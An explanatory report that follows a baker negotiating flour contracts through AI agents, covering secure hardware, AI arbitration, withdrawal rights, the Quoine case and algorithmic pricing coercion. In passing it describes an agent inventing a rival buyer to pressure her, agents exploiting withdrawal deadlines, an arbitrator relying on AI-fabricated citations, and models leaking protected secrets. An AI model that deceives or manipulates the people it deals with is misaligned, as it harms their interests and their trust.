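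Rosa also has to consider where the machine is kept. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both attacks require physical access, so a guarded data centre resists them better than an ordinary office. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's protected graphics chips, notes that the design is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Rosa should therefore refuse to use a machine on the mill's premises.

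Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a number of them, *k*, would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each colluder has an independent chance *p* of exposing the theft, exposure costs every colluder a penalty *C*, and otherwise they share the secret's value equally. Theft then doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth at most

*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*] / (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

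With *p* = 50% and a penalty of €10,000, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to €10,000. If three providers would have to collude, the limit is €210,000. The calculation assumes that detection is independent across providers, so a flaw shared by all their chips would undermine it.

An AI model can reveal a secret in its answers even if the hardware protecting it is perfect. Duddu and He found that models in protected hardware still leaked sensitive inputs. They trained their model to resist such leaks and added a monitor that rewords suspicious answers. In their tests, these defenses left negligible leakage and lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

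An agent also has to recognise when it is safe to disclose information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each model revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The hardware and its attestation were simulated.

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
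| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| The same claim, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A passed check affected the models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less than they had when given only the claim. The second row is the most dangerous for Rosa, because a mill could tell her agent that the channel is secure without proving it. She should have ordinary software verify the attestation and hand over the method only if the check passes, so that her agent never has to judge whether the channel is secure.

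### AI arbitrators

Arbitration is the only job on the list for which a major institution already uses an AI system. The American Arbitration Association launched the system on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It began with two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and both parties have to opt in. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

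The software summarises each side's claims, and the parties check that it has understood them. It then analyses the case, and a human arbitrator reviews the result, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well, and advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* cites a larger time saving from the association, from 60–75 days to 30–45. According to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. Rosa should therefore treat the early savings figures as forecasts. If she wants this option, she should write it into the contract, because a mill that expects to lose won't agree to it later.

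Human review protects a party only if the human actually does the review. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a Canadian dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in which the arbitrator relied on court cases and legal writings invented by an AI. The Québec Superior Court annulled the award because the parties had chosen a person to make the decision, and that person had in effect delegated it. The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI, and the award could have stood if the arbitrator had verified the sources.

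Consumers in the European Union are getting a similar safeguard. *Amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2025) states in its preamble that the parties should know in advance if automated tools will help decide their case and be able to have a person review the outcome. Rosa buys flour as a business, so she would have to negotiate those rights herself.

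### Whose side the third party is on

If an arbitrator charges €1,500 to decide a dispute, Rosa can't sensibly pay for a decision about an €840 delivery. The mill might offer to pay the whole fee, but then the arbitrator has a reason to favor the mill, which could bring in fifty disputes a year, while Rosa may have one in ten years.

Experience with human third parties suggests this worry is justified. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported illegal emissions as legal. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work by repeating measurements. The reports became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Rosa and the mill could copy this by paying equal shares into a fund and choosing the laboratory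 at random from a list.

Giving both sides an equal say in choosing the third party doesn't always make the choice fair. In American disputes between investors and brokerage firms, both sides can strike names from a random list of arbitrators. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were still 40% more likely to be selected, apparently because the firms knew the arbitrators' records and the investors didn't. If past awards are public, Rosa's own AI agent could read all of them in minutes, just as the other side's could. In this way, AI may help the occasional customer more than the frequent one.

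Parties can also use software that decides disputes to prepare for them. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* (2026) uses the AI Arbitrator to produce a non-binding decision before anyone files a case. Rosa could use it to find out whether her complaint is worth pursuing. A mill could use it to learn which contract wordings and arguments tend to win, and would recover the cost over many disputes. The human arbitrator is some protection against the mill doing this, and the association could add more by limiting how often a customer may test variations of the same case.

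If both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly estimates that Rosa's baking method is worth only €5,000 to the mill. The agents would agree on €4,500, halfway between that and her €4,000, and she would get €2,500 less than she should. Her minimum price wouldn't protect her, because €4,500 is above it. Stephenson and colleagues list such correlated errors among the limits of their proposal. An AI arbitrator built on the same model might share the bias. Rosa should ask which models the mill and the arbitrator use, and choose a different one for her agent.

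Finally, a few companies could control most of these services. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make much of the secure hardware, and large cloud providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent it out. If most mills sold through one platform, that platform could charge 5% of each contract. On a €42,000 contract that is €2,100, which would push Rosa over her limit. A rival that charged 1% would cost her €420, but it would be useless to her until the mills joined it too, so competition may be slow to bring fees down. A group of bakeries could speed this up by switching together.

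Regulation helps in some ways. EU law gives customers a right to switch cloud providers, which makes it easier for a small platform to leave an expensive one. According to Conflict of Laws, new EU rules also require the bodies that resolve consumer disputes to report on traders who systematically ignore the outcomes. Neither rule stops a single platform from supplying Rosa's agent, holding her money and judging her complaints. She can avoid that by using a bank for the escrow, a separate laboratory for the tests and an arbitrator with no ties to the platform, though she will pay more in fees.

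## Undoing a deal through withdrawal rights, staged performance and the courts

Rosa can set a good limit, hire a loyal agent, have an independent laboratory test the flour, and still sign a contract she regrets. She can then get out of it only if the law or the contract lets her. Courts seldom release people from contracts just because they are bad bargains, so she should arrange a way out before she signs.

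### What a cooling-off period can repair

During a cooling-off period after signing, one side may withdraw without giving a reason. This works well against haste and pressure. In the earlier example, an offer that expired overnight cost Rosa €1,250 on average, because she couldn't wait for a second quote. If she could withdraw within 14 days, she would sign tonight, get the quote next week and keep the better contract, so the supplier would gain nothing from the deadline.

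The right also helps when she learns something after signing. A test bake might produce heavy bread, or she might find out that the agent made up the other bakery that it said was about to take the contract.

The right to withdraw helps much less with terms Rosa never understood. Suppose clause 31 lets the mill add a surcharge after six months. If she missed the clause before signing, she will probably miss it during the two weeks that follow, because nothing in that time draws her attention to it. She also can't return flour that she has baked into bread or mixed with other flour in a silo. And if she has already dropped her old supplier, withdrawing from the new contract may leave her with nobody who can deliver on Monday.

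### What the right costs

In a 2011 article, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner explained the right to withdraw as a trade-off. Buyers often learn what goods are worth to them only by having them, but the goods can lose value in the meantime.

Say Rosa wants a dough mixer that costs the seller €3,000 to supply, and competition keeps the price at cost. There is a 70% chance that the mixer suits her dough and is worth €5,000 to her, and a 30% chance that it doesn't and is worth only €1,000. She can find out only by using it. If she must keep it, her average gain is 0.7 × €5,000 + 0.3 × €1,000 − €3,000 = €800.

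If Rosa can return the mixer for a full refund, she sends it back 30% of the time. The seller then has a used mixer and raises the price to cover the loss. Whether Rosa ends up better off depends on what the used mixer is worth.

| | Used mixer worth €2,400 | Used mixer worth €500 |
|---|---|---|
| Price without a right to return | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Rosa's average gain | €800 | €800 |
| Price with free returns | €3,257 | €4,071 |
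| Rosa's average gain | €1,220 | €650 |

In the last column, free returns make her worse off. She sends back a mixer that is worth €1,000 to her and only €500 to the seller, and she pays for that waste through the higher price. The seller can prevent this by keeping the price at €3,000 and deducting the lost value from the refund. She then returns the mixer only if it is worth more to the seller than to her, and her average gain is €1,220 in the first case and €800 in the second.

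A buyer who already knows that the mixer suits her dough pays €257 extra for a right she will never use, which is a reason to let sellers offer the right as a paid option. But a buyer whom an agent has rushed or misled doesn't know she needs the right, and a dishonest seller has the least reason to offer it, so there is also a case for making it compulsory where pressure is common.

Flour loses little value in two weeks, but its market price moves. A right to cancel a fixed-price contract within ten working days therefore costs the mill money if Rosa uses it whenever the price falls. With the daily price swings of €4 a tonne assumed earlier, the cost is about 0.4 × €4 × √10 = €5.06 a tonne, or €506 on her 100 tonnes.

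### Who has the right now

The European Union's main law on consumer withdrawal, *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or by post. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery, and for services, when the parties make the contract. If the seller fails to tell the buyer about the right, the period is extended by up to twelve months. The buyer usually pays to send the goods back and for any value they lost because she did more than try them out, much like the deduction in the mixer example.

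The exceptions follow a similar logic, since most cover cases where a late cancellation would leave the seller with something it can't sell. They include:

- goods made to the buyer's specifications;
- goods that spoil quickly, or that mix inseparably with others after delivery, such as flour in a silo;
- sealed goods that the buyer has opened, if hygiene makes them unsuitable for return;
- car rental, hotel rooms and catering for a particular date;
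- anything whose price depends on financial-market movements the seller can't control.

So the renters in Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, who often missed the deadline for cancelling an extra, could not have relied on this right. The right's limits are also unclear for some digital goods. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked lawmakers to clarify that consumer law, including the right of withdrawal, covers all in-app purchases.

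Consumers have had difficulty using the right of withdrawal. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes consumers who had to search for forms, draft emails or work through customer support. The Council of the EU argued that leaving a distance contract should be no more burdensome than entering it. New rules, which according to Mondaq apply from 19 June 2026, require online sellers to provide a withdrawal function with two steps, one to withdraw and one to confirm. Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) gives the official wording, which requires the seller to label the function "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, display it prominently and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period.

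Such a button matters even more to people who rely on software, because the AI assistant in the car-rental simulation could seldom cancel by phone. But the new function takes effect through national laws, and Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* (2026) reported in May that Belgium had not yet passed its law.

American consumers have a narrower federal right under the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, which lets them cancel certain sales until midnight of the third business day. The rule covers sales of at least $25 at the buyer's home and at least $130 at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. It was a response to door-to-door selling, and it doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone. A consumer who accepts an AI agent's offer on a website therefore can't cancel under the rule, although a state law or the seller's returns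 policy may help.

Rosa gets nothing from either law when she buys flour for her business. If she wants a cooling-off period, she has to negotiate one.

### What new EU law may add for AI agents

In a 2025 paper, legal scholar Christoph Busch urged lawmakers to cover AI agents explicitly in the EU's planned consumer law. He argues that rules assuming a human buyer must change to work when machines carry out transactions (as summarised in Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). For example, a false countdown might mislead a shopping agent without any person seeing it.

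The Commission's proposal, published on 11 November 2026, covers AI agents. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), consumers will have "clear rights" when they use an AI agent to buy for them, and a right to reach a human in customer service. The package would also ban false claims that a product is nearly sold out, curb unwanted automatic renewals and clarify how to cancel a digital media subscription within the withdrawal period.

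Specialists are divided or undecided about how much this will achieve. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, put off judging how well it protects consumers where AI agents are concerned. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomed much of the proposal but argued that it still leaves too much to users.

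It is also far from law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states' Council have not yet taken positions, and that the rules would apply twelve months after they enter into force. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) concerns only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would protect Rosa when she buys shoes but not when she buys flour.

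### Whether people use it

The American law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods and reported in 2014 that very few customers cancelled. He called the written notices "illusory" protection, and his results suggested that telling customers aloud that they can cancel works better than giving them a form.

A low cancellation rate doesn't prove that the right to cancel fails. Most customers may have been content, and some sellers may have behaved better because customers could cancel. Sovern also had to rely on businesses' own reports. But the finding fits the simulated renters' missed deadlines. Online shoppers in Germany, by contrast, return roughly half of their fashion parcels. They can see at once that trousers don't fit, but having 14 days doesn't make a bad clause easier to spot.

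A second assumption behind cooling-off periods is that people decide better once they are calm. Experiments with the ultimatum game partly test this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. Those players accepted well over half of the low offers, compared with fewer than a fifth among players who did not have to wait.

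Other experiments found weaker effects. Ronald Bosman and colleagues (2001) saw no change after an hour's wait. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015) tested a 24-hour delay online. It reduced refusals of unfair offers when players were dividing tickets for large lottery prizes, but not small amounts of cash.

Where delay had an effect, it made people accept more poor offers. That can be sensible in a game played once, since a small amount is better than nothing. But it means that Rosa can't count on a night's sleep to make her bargain harder. If the agent offers her flour at €499, anger might make her refuse on Monday, but by Tuesday she may reason that €100 is still €100. She has to rely on her €8,000 threshold instead. In these experiments, the delay also came before the decision. After signing, she would have to change her mind and act on it, which is harder than giving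 a different answer at the start.

To account for the inertia, her contract could lapse after 14 days unless she confirms it, instead of letting her withdraw within that time. She would need a reminder, because if she forgot, she would lose a contract that might have saved her €8,500. But no one could bind her for a year just because she failed to act.

### Taking the flour in stages

Rosa may need more than two weeks to discover a problem, but she shouldn't be stuck with it for a year. Staged performance divides the contract into parts and lets her stop between them.

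At her current price, a year's flour costs €50,000. If she paid it all in advance and the mill went bankrupt the next day, she could lose the whole sum. If she instead buys the flour in ten instalments of €5,000 and can exit after each, she risks at most €5,000 at a time. At her limit of €42,000 a year, the most she risks falls to €4,200. Each instalment is ten tonnes, which the mill would deliver in five loads because she can store only two tonnes.

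This caps what she can lose in payments, but a contaminated load could cost her far more in spoiled bread and lost customers than she paid for the flour. The cap also depends on her noticing a problem before she pays again. If a defect takes three months to appear, she may have paid for three instalments by then.

Stages also affect when a dishonest mill would cheat. Suppose the mill earns €200 on each instalment at €420 a tonne, and could save another €600 by sending poor flour once, after which Rosa would leave. If it cheats on the first instalment, it earns €800. If it waits until the tenth and last, it earns 10 × €200 + €600 = €2,600. The mill therefore gains most by cheating on the last instalment, which makes the first nine fairly safe.

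Rosa could pay for the last instalment only after a test bake. But then the mill would have to trust her to pay, so an escrow account would suit both sides better.

The supplier will want something in return for the exits. If the price is fixed at €415, a free right to leave costs the mill money in the same way as an offer that stays open. With the same daily price swings as before and 25 working days between instalments, her right to skip instalment *k* is worth about

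0.4 × €4 × √(25 × (*k* − 1)) = €8 × √(*k* − 1) per tonne.

The average over ten instalments is €15.44 a tonne, or €1,544 a year. This is an upper bound because it assumes that she can decide on each instalment separately, and leaving for good is worth less. Still, if a mill added even a third of this amount to its price, the price would exceed her limit of €420.

She can offer concessions that cost her less. Linking the price to a published flour price would again remove the charge for market risk. The mill may still have reserved a lorry and bought grain for her, so it might ask for 30 days' notice or an exit fee, which her mandate already allows up to €500. A minimum purchase of two instalments would also help the mill recover its setup costs, but it would double her possible loss to €8,400.

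The mill may ask for the same right to leave. Under a fixed price, it would leave whenever flour became scarce, which is when she would have the most trouble finding another supplier. She could refuse the request or require 90 days' notice from the mill.

### When a machine makes the mistake

If the contract gives Rosa no way out, she can try to persuade a court that it rests on a mistake. The traditional rule in English law, which Singapore's courts largely share, is narrow. If she thinks the contract promises flour from this year's harvest, and the mill knows she thinks so but means to send last year's, her mistake is about a term of the contract and the mill can't hold her to it. But if she knows the contract promises no particular harvest and merely assumes the flour is new, her mistake is about the circumstances, and she is bound even if the mill noticed and kept quiet.

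The rule can be harsh. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim for shipping delays after its employee got a date wrong by eleven days. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the court upheld the settlement.

Courts may refuse to enforce a deal made at an obviously mistaken price. In 2005, Singapore's highest court refused to enforce orders for more than a thousand laser printers because the buyers knew the price had to be wrong. A website had listed the printers at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854.

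In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied about 98% of its market-making trades with its own software. B2C2 traded on the exchange using a program, written by its director, that offered to sell one cryptocurrency, Ether, for another, Bitcoin. When there were too few other offers for the program to calculate a price, it defaulted to 10 Bitcoin per Ether. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04.

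1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped making new offers.
2. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay Ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.
4. The best price available was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. In 13 trades, the two customers paid 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have cost about 12 Bitcoin.
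5. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that this statement was not part of the contract.

The majority also rejected the argument from mistake, for two reasons. First, the programs had done what their programmers designed them to do, so the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades. Second, even a mistake about the terms would have counted only if B2C2 had known or should have known about it. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, the judges looked at what the programmer had in mind. They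 asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. They accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm. He had lowered the fallback price twice, the second time from 50 Bitcoin to 10.

The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract, so if someone learns of an error and leaves the program running to exploit it, that knowledge counts. If Rosa discovers that her agent confuses decimal points and commas, she should therefore warn her suppliers at once, because a supplier that knows of the fault would find it harder to enforce a contract that resulted from it.

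The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand. He thought the court should ask how any reasonable trader would have viewed the trades, given the facts. The answer was hardly in doubt, because B2C2's director had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have allowed a reversal as long as it didn't harm an innocent third party.

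His view seems closer to the printer case, since a person who accepts an absurd price loses the bargain and it is odd that using a program should let them keep it. The majority's view makes trades more certain, which matters when software resells its purchases within minutes. B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades.

The difference between the two tests matters to Rosa only when an error is glaring. Suppose her agent signs for flour at €4,190 a tonne because it misread €419.0. Under Mance's test, she could almost certainly get out of the contract. Under the majority's test, she would have to show what the people behind the supplier's agent knew or intended. If the supplier's agent instead talked her into paying €430 when she could have paid €420, she could not get out of the contract under either test.

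It is also unclear how the majority's test would work with modern AI agents. The judges limited it to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that might have "a mind of its own". A language model can propose a price that no programmer chose or thought about. Asking what the programmer had in mind would then reveal little, unless a company had trained or instructed the agent to look for other people's errors.

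### Rules written for automated contracts

American state law has a specific rule for a person who makes an error while dealing with a machine. It comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Suppose Rosa means to order two tonnes from an American mill's automated ordering system and types 20. She can undo the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she does the following once she notices:

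- she promptly tells the mill about the error and that she didn't mean to be bound;
- she takes reasonable steps to return the flour, following the mill's reasonable instructions;
- she hasn't used the flour or benefited from it.

The mill can't remove this protection in its terms. But the protection doesn't apply if the mill shows a screen that reads "You are ordering 20 tonnes. Is this correct?", because that gives Rosa a chance to correct the error. The rule covers a person's slips, not poor judgement, so it wouldn't free her from a bad price she meant to accept. It also wouldn't apply if her AI agent had typed the 20, and she would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

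The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as a framework for contracts that involve AI, including deals between machines. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote that December. A model law is not binding until a country enacts it.

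Most of UNCITRAL's text makes automated deals harder to escape. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a system's actions count as those of whoever uses it, so Rosa is treated as having signed even a foolish contract that her agent signs. An unexpected result alone does not change that.

Under one article, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This would probably cover the €4,190 flour. But countries may leave the article out, and a supplier's standard terms may exclude it. The article also doesn't specify when the other party must have known. That was the main difficulty in *Quoine*, where B2C2's director understood what had happened only the next morning.

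Rosa can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a rule for pricing errors into the contract. Stock exchanges have such rules. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. Her contract could void any deal priced more than 20% above a published flour price unless a person on each side has confirmed the price. With flour at €415, the rule would apply to any price above €498.

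### How a fast agent could exploit the right

An agent that knows about a 14-day withdrawal period can delay the harm until day 15. Under EU law, when a seller delivers goods regularly over a period, the 14 days start with the first delivery. If a contract for home coffee deliveries has a low price for two months and a high one afterwards, the right to withdraw expires long before the first expensive invoice. A flour contract could similarly charge €410 a tonne for two months and €440 for the other ten. The average is €435, well above Rosa's limit, but everything she sees in the first fortnight looks fine. She should have a new chance to leave whenever a price rises or a new charge appears.

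The agent could also use a right to cancel for the supplier's benefit. Suppose the supplier signs 1,000 fixed-price contracts like Rosa's, and both sides have ten working days to withdraw. If the price of flour rises, the agent cancels all of them within a second and sells the flour for more. If the price falls, it keeps the contracts that bakery owners have been too busy to cancel. By the earlier formula, the supplier's right to cancel is worth about €506 per contract, or €506,000 in total.

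Buyers' agents can do similar things to sellers. Rosa's shopping assistant could order ten mixers for her to compare in her kitchen, then return nine. The right to withdraw costs sellers little partly because few people use it, but assistants that never forget a deadline would use it more often. Sellers would then raise their prices, as in the mixer example, and people who still shop for themselves would pay more too. A charge for lost value and return transport would discourage such orders while still letting a buyer leave a deal she regrets.

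An agent may also try to talk her out of withdrawing. On day 13, it could offer her a €200 discount for giving up her right to withdraw, even though the second mill's contract would cost her €1,500 less. She should compare such an offer with her alternatives, as she would a new contract.

For her flour, a clause could deal with these problems together:

> Rosa may withdraw by email until 14 days after the first delivery, paying only for the flour she has opened. The price follows the published flour price until then and stays fixed afterward. If the mill raises a price or adds a charge, Rosa has another 14 days to leave, and nobody may ask her to give up this right in advance. The mill may not withdraw.

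Because the price follows the market during the first window, neither side can profit from price movements by cancelling or delaying. The mill still risks losing the money it spends preparing her order. If preparation costs €150 and she withdraws from one contract in ten, the mill needs about €15 per contract to cover the loss, compared with €506 if the price were fixed from the start.

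## Setting a policy for repeated dealings with a faster counterpart

Rosa will need flour again next year, and by then the supplier's agent will have a record of every offer she accepted, refused or took a week to answer. In the trading races described earlier, a slow trader lost money on single trades. In repeated dealings, a fast agent can also choose this year's offers to influence what she does next year.

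The best field evidence comes from competing shops, which have adjusted their prices to each other at different speeds for years.

### Fast and slow shops

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers for about a year and a half. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed its prices daily, and two changed theirs weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

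The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. After a weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for the same product 0.8 more times over the next three days than its usual 5.7.

Slow retailers might also charge more because their costs are higher or their customers are more loyal. Brown and MacKay estimated shipping costs by comparing packs of different sizes, and found that those costs explained little of the price gap. They then fitted a model that allows for differences in customers, and used it to calculate what the five retailers would charge if they all set their prices at the same moment. Compared with that case, unequal speed raised average prices by 5.2% and increased every seller's profit, by 22% for the fastest retailer and about 4% for the weekly ones. The 5.2% is a rough estimate, because the model assumes equal costs and uses Google searches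 to approximate market shares.

Why would a slow shop stop competing on price? Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, give a numerical example that fits Rosa's other business, selling bread. Suppose a supermarket across the road sells similar loaves. Call the price of a loaf minus its cost the margin, and scale their example up so that each shop sells this many loaves a week:

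1,000 − 750 × (its own margin in euros) + 500 × (the other shop's margin in euros).

If both set their prices at the same time, each settles on a margin of €1, sells 750 loaves and earns €750. Rosa can't earn more by changing her margin while the supermarket stays at €1. Raising it to €1.14, for example, would cut her earnings to €735.

Now the supermarket installs software that reads Rosa's prices and immediately sets whatever margin earns the supermarket most, which is (€2 + Rosa's margin) / 3. If she raises her margin to €1.14, the software raises the supermarket's to €1.05. She loses fewer customers than before and earns €762, while the supermarket undercuts her by nine cents and earns €823. If she goes back to €1, the software lowers the supermarket's margin too, and she earns €750 again. Price cuts no longer win her many customers, so she stops making them.

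Rosa gains slightly as a seller of bread, but she is the customer when she buys flour. If unequal speed raised flour prices as much as the model suggests it raised medicine prices, it would account for about €2,050 of a €41,500 contract. Sealed bids with a common deadline would help, because no mill could react to another's price before she chose.

### How speed and commitment combine

The 2025 model adds commitment. It describes the fast shop with two quantities:

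- Speed, written α, is the share of each pricing period during which the fast shop's price already responds to the slow shop's. If Rosa can change her prices once an hour and the supermarket every 15 minutes, α is 3/4.
- Commitment, written βγ, combines γ, the chance that the supermarket leaves its software unchanged from one period to the next, with β, the weight it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's.

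The supermarket uses them like this:

1. It picks a target margin for itself and another for Rosa. It programs its software to charge its own target for as long as Rosa charges hers.
2. If she charges anything else, the software switches to the margin that earns the supermarket most against hers.
3. Rosa knows how the software behaves and chooses the margin that earns her most this week.
4. The supermarket leaves the software alone, so she faces the same rule next week.

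| The supermarket has | Its margin | Rosa's margin | Its weekly profit | Rosa's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | €1.00 | €1.00 | €750 | €750 |
| Full commitment only | €1.14 | €1.05 | €762 | €823 |
| Full speed only | €1.05 | €1.14 | €823 | €762 |
| Both | €1.93 | €2.15 | about €1,210 | €762 |

Speed alone isn't enough for Rosa to go up to €2.15. If she did, the supermarket would prefer to cut its margin to €1.38, earning €1,435 that week and leaving her about €170. She can foresee this, so she stays at €1.14.

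Commitment alone doesn't work either. If the supermarket promised to hold its margin at €1.93, Rosa could charge €1.31 all week. She would earn almost €1,290, and the supermarket would earn about €400.

With both, the software responds immediately to any undercutting, so Rosa can earn at most €762 by disobeying. The commitment keeps the supermarket from undercutting her when she obeys. The supermarket therefore only has to leave her €762 and can keep everything above that. If the two shops had formed a cartel, each would have charged a margin of €2 and earned €1,000. Coercion earns the supermarket more than €1,000 and leaves bread buyers worse off than under a cartel.

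The effect appears even at moderate values. With full commitment, the supermarket earns more than its cartel share once α passes about one half. Adding competitors weakens coercion only slowly, and a fast firm facing ten slow rivals still keeps prices 18% above the competitive level. But these results come from theory and simulation, and Brown and MacKay leave the question of how far real pricing software behaves this way to future research.

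### Learning the wrong lesson from profits

Now suppose Rosa doesn't know the software exists and looks only at her own margin and weekly profit. If profit rose after she last changed her margin, she moves the margin further in the same direction. If profit fell, she moves it back. When both shops learn this way and set their prices at the same time, they end up at the competitive margin of €1.

The supermarket now programs its software to charge 92% of whatever margin Rosa charges.

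| Rosa's margin | Her weekly profit |
|---|---|
| €1.00 | €710 |
| €1.20 | €782 |
| €1.50 | €848 |
| €1.72 | €862 |
| €2.00 | €840 |

Each increase earns her more until she reaches €1.72. She wrongly concludes that her customers hardly care about the price, but the supermarket has been raising its own price alongside hers. The supermarket ends up earning about €1,070 a week.

In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, with α at 0.7, the slow firm needed only about 20 price changes to reach the target. That would take about five months for a shop that changes its prices weekly. Random swings in demand made the firm's path less direct, but on average it ended in the same place.

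Rosa could find out what is happening by writing down the supermarket's price next to her own each week. Similarly, if the flour price goes up when she asks for large deliveries, she may conclude that large deliveries are expensive, even if the agent raised the price only to steer her towards small ones. She could find out which it was by getting quotes from other mills for the same delivery.

### Two studies of petrol stations

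*Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial platform through which Melbourne's major petrol retailers used to share their station prices almost in real time. Australia's competition regulator sued the platform and the retailers. After the settlement, one retailer lost access to the detailed data while its rivals kept theirs.

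Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition softened and margins rose when less information was shared. They attribute this to "strategic ignorance". A retailer that can't see its rivals' latest prices can't respond to each one, so its rivals can treat its own price as a commitment. In a follow-up, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing a single firm from an information-sharing platform may do nothing to stop coordination.

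Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. In their 2020 draft, they reported that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. They also found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. A webinar notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives the increase as 30% in markets with two or three stations, all using the software.

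The Melbourne result fits Brown and MacKay's theory that unequal speed or information raises prices. The German result fits less well, because under that theory one fast station facing a slow one should have been enough to raise prices. It suggests instead that the two programs learned to collude, or that each committed to responding to the other's price. Rosa therefore can't assume that flour will get cheaper once the slower mills buy the same software as the fast one.

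### How an opponent exploits a learner

Rosa's trial-and-error pricing was a habit that a faster shop could steer. Learning theory offers a way to tell which habits are vulnerable.

Suppose a learner chooses from the same list of actions in every round. Its regret is what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds, minus what the learner earned. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other side does. Several simple rules achieve this, and many of them mostly choose the action that would have earned the most so far.

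*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game in which an opponent exploits this seemingly sensible way of choosing. In Rosa's version, a new mill decides each week whether to use fresh or old wheat, and she buys its standard flour, its premium flour, or flour from her old mill. The table gives her weekly gain in euros, followed by the new mill's.

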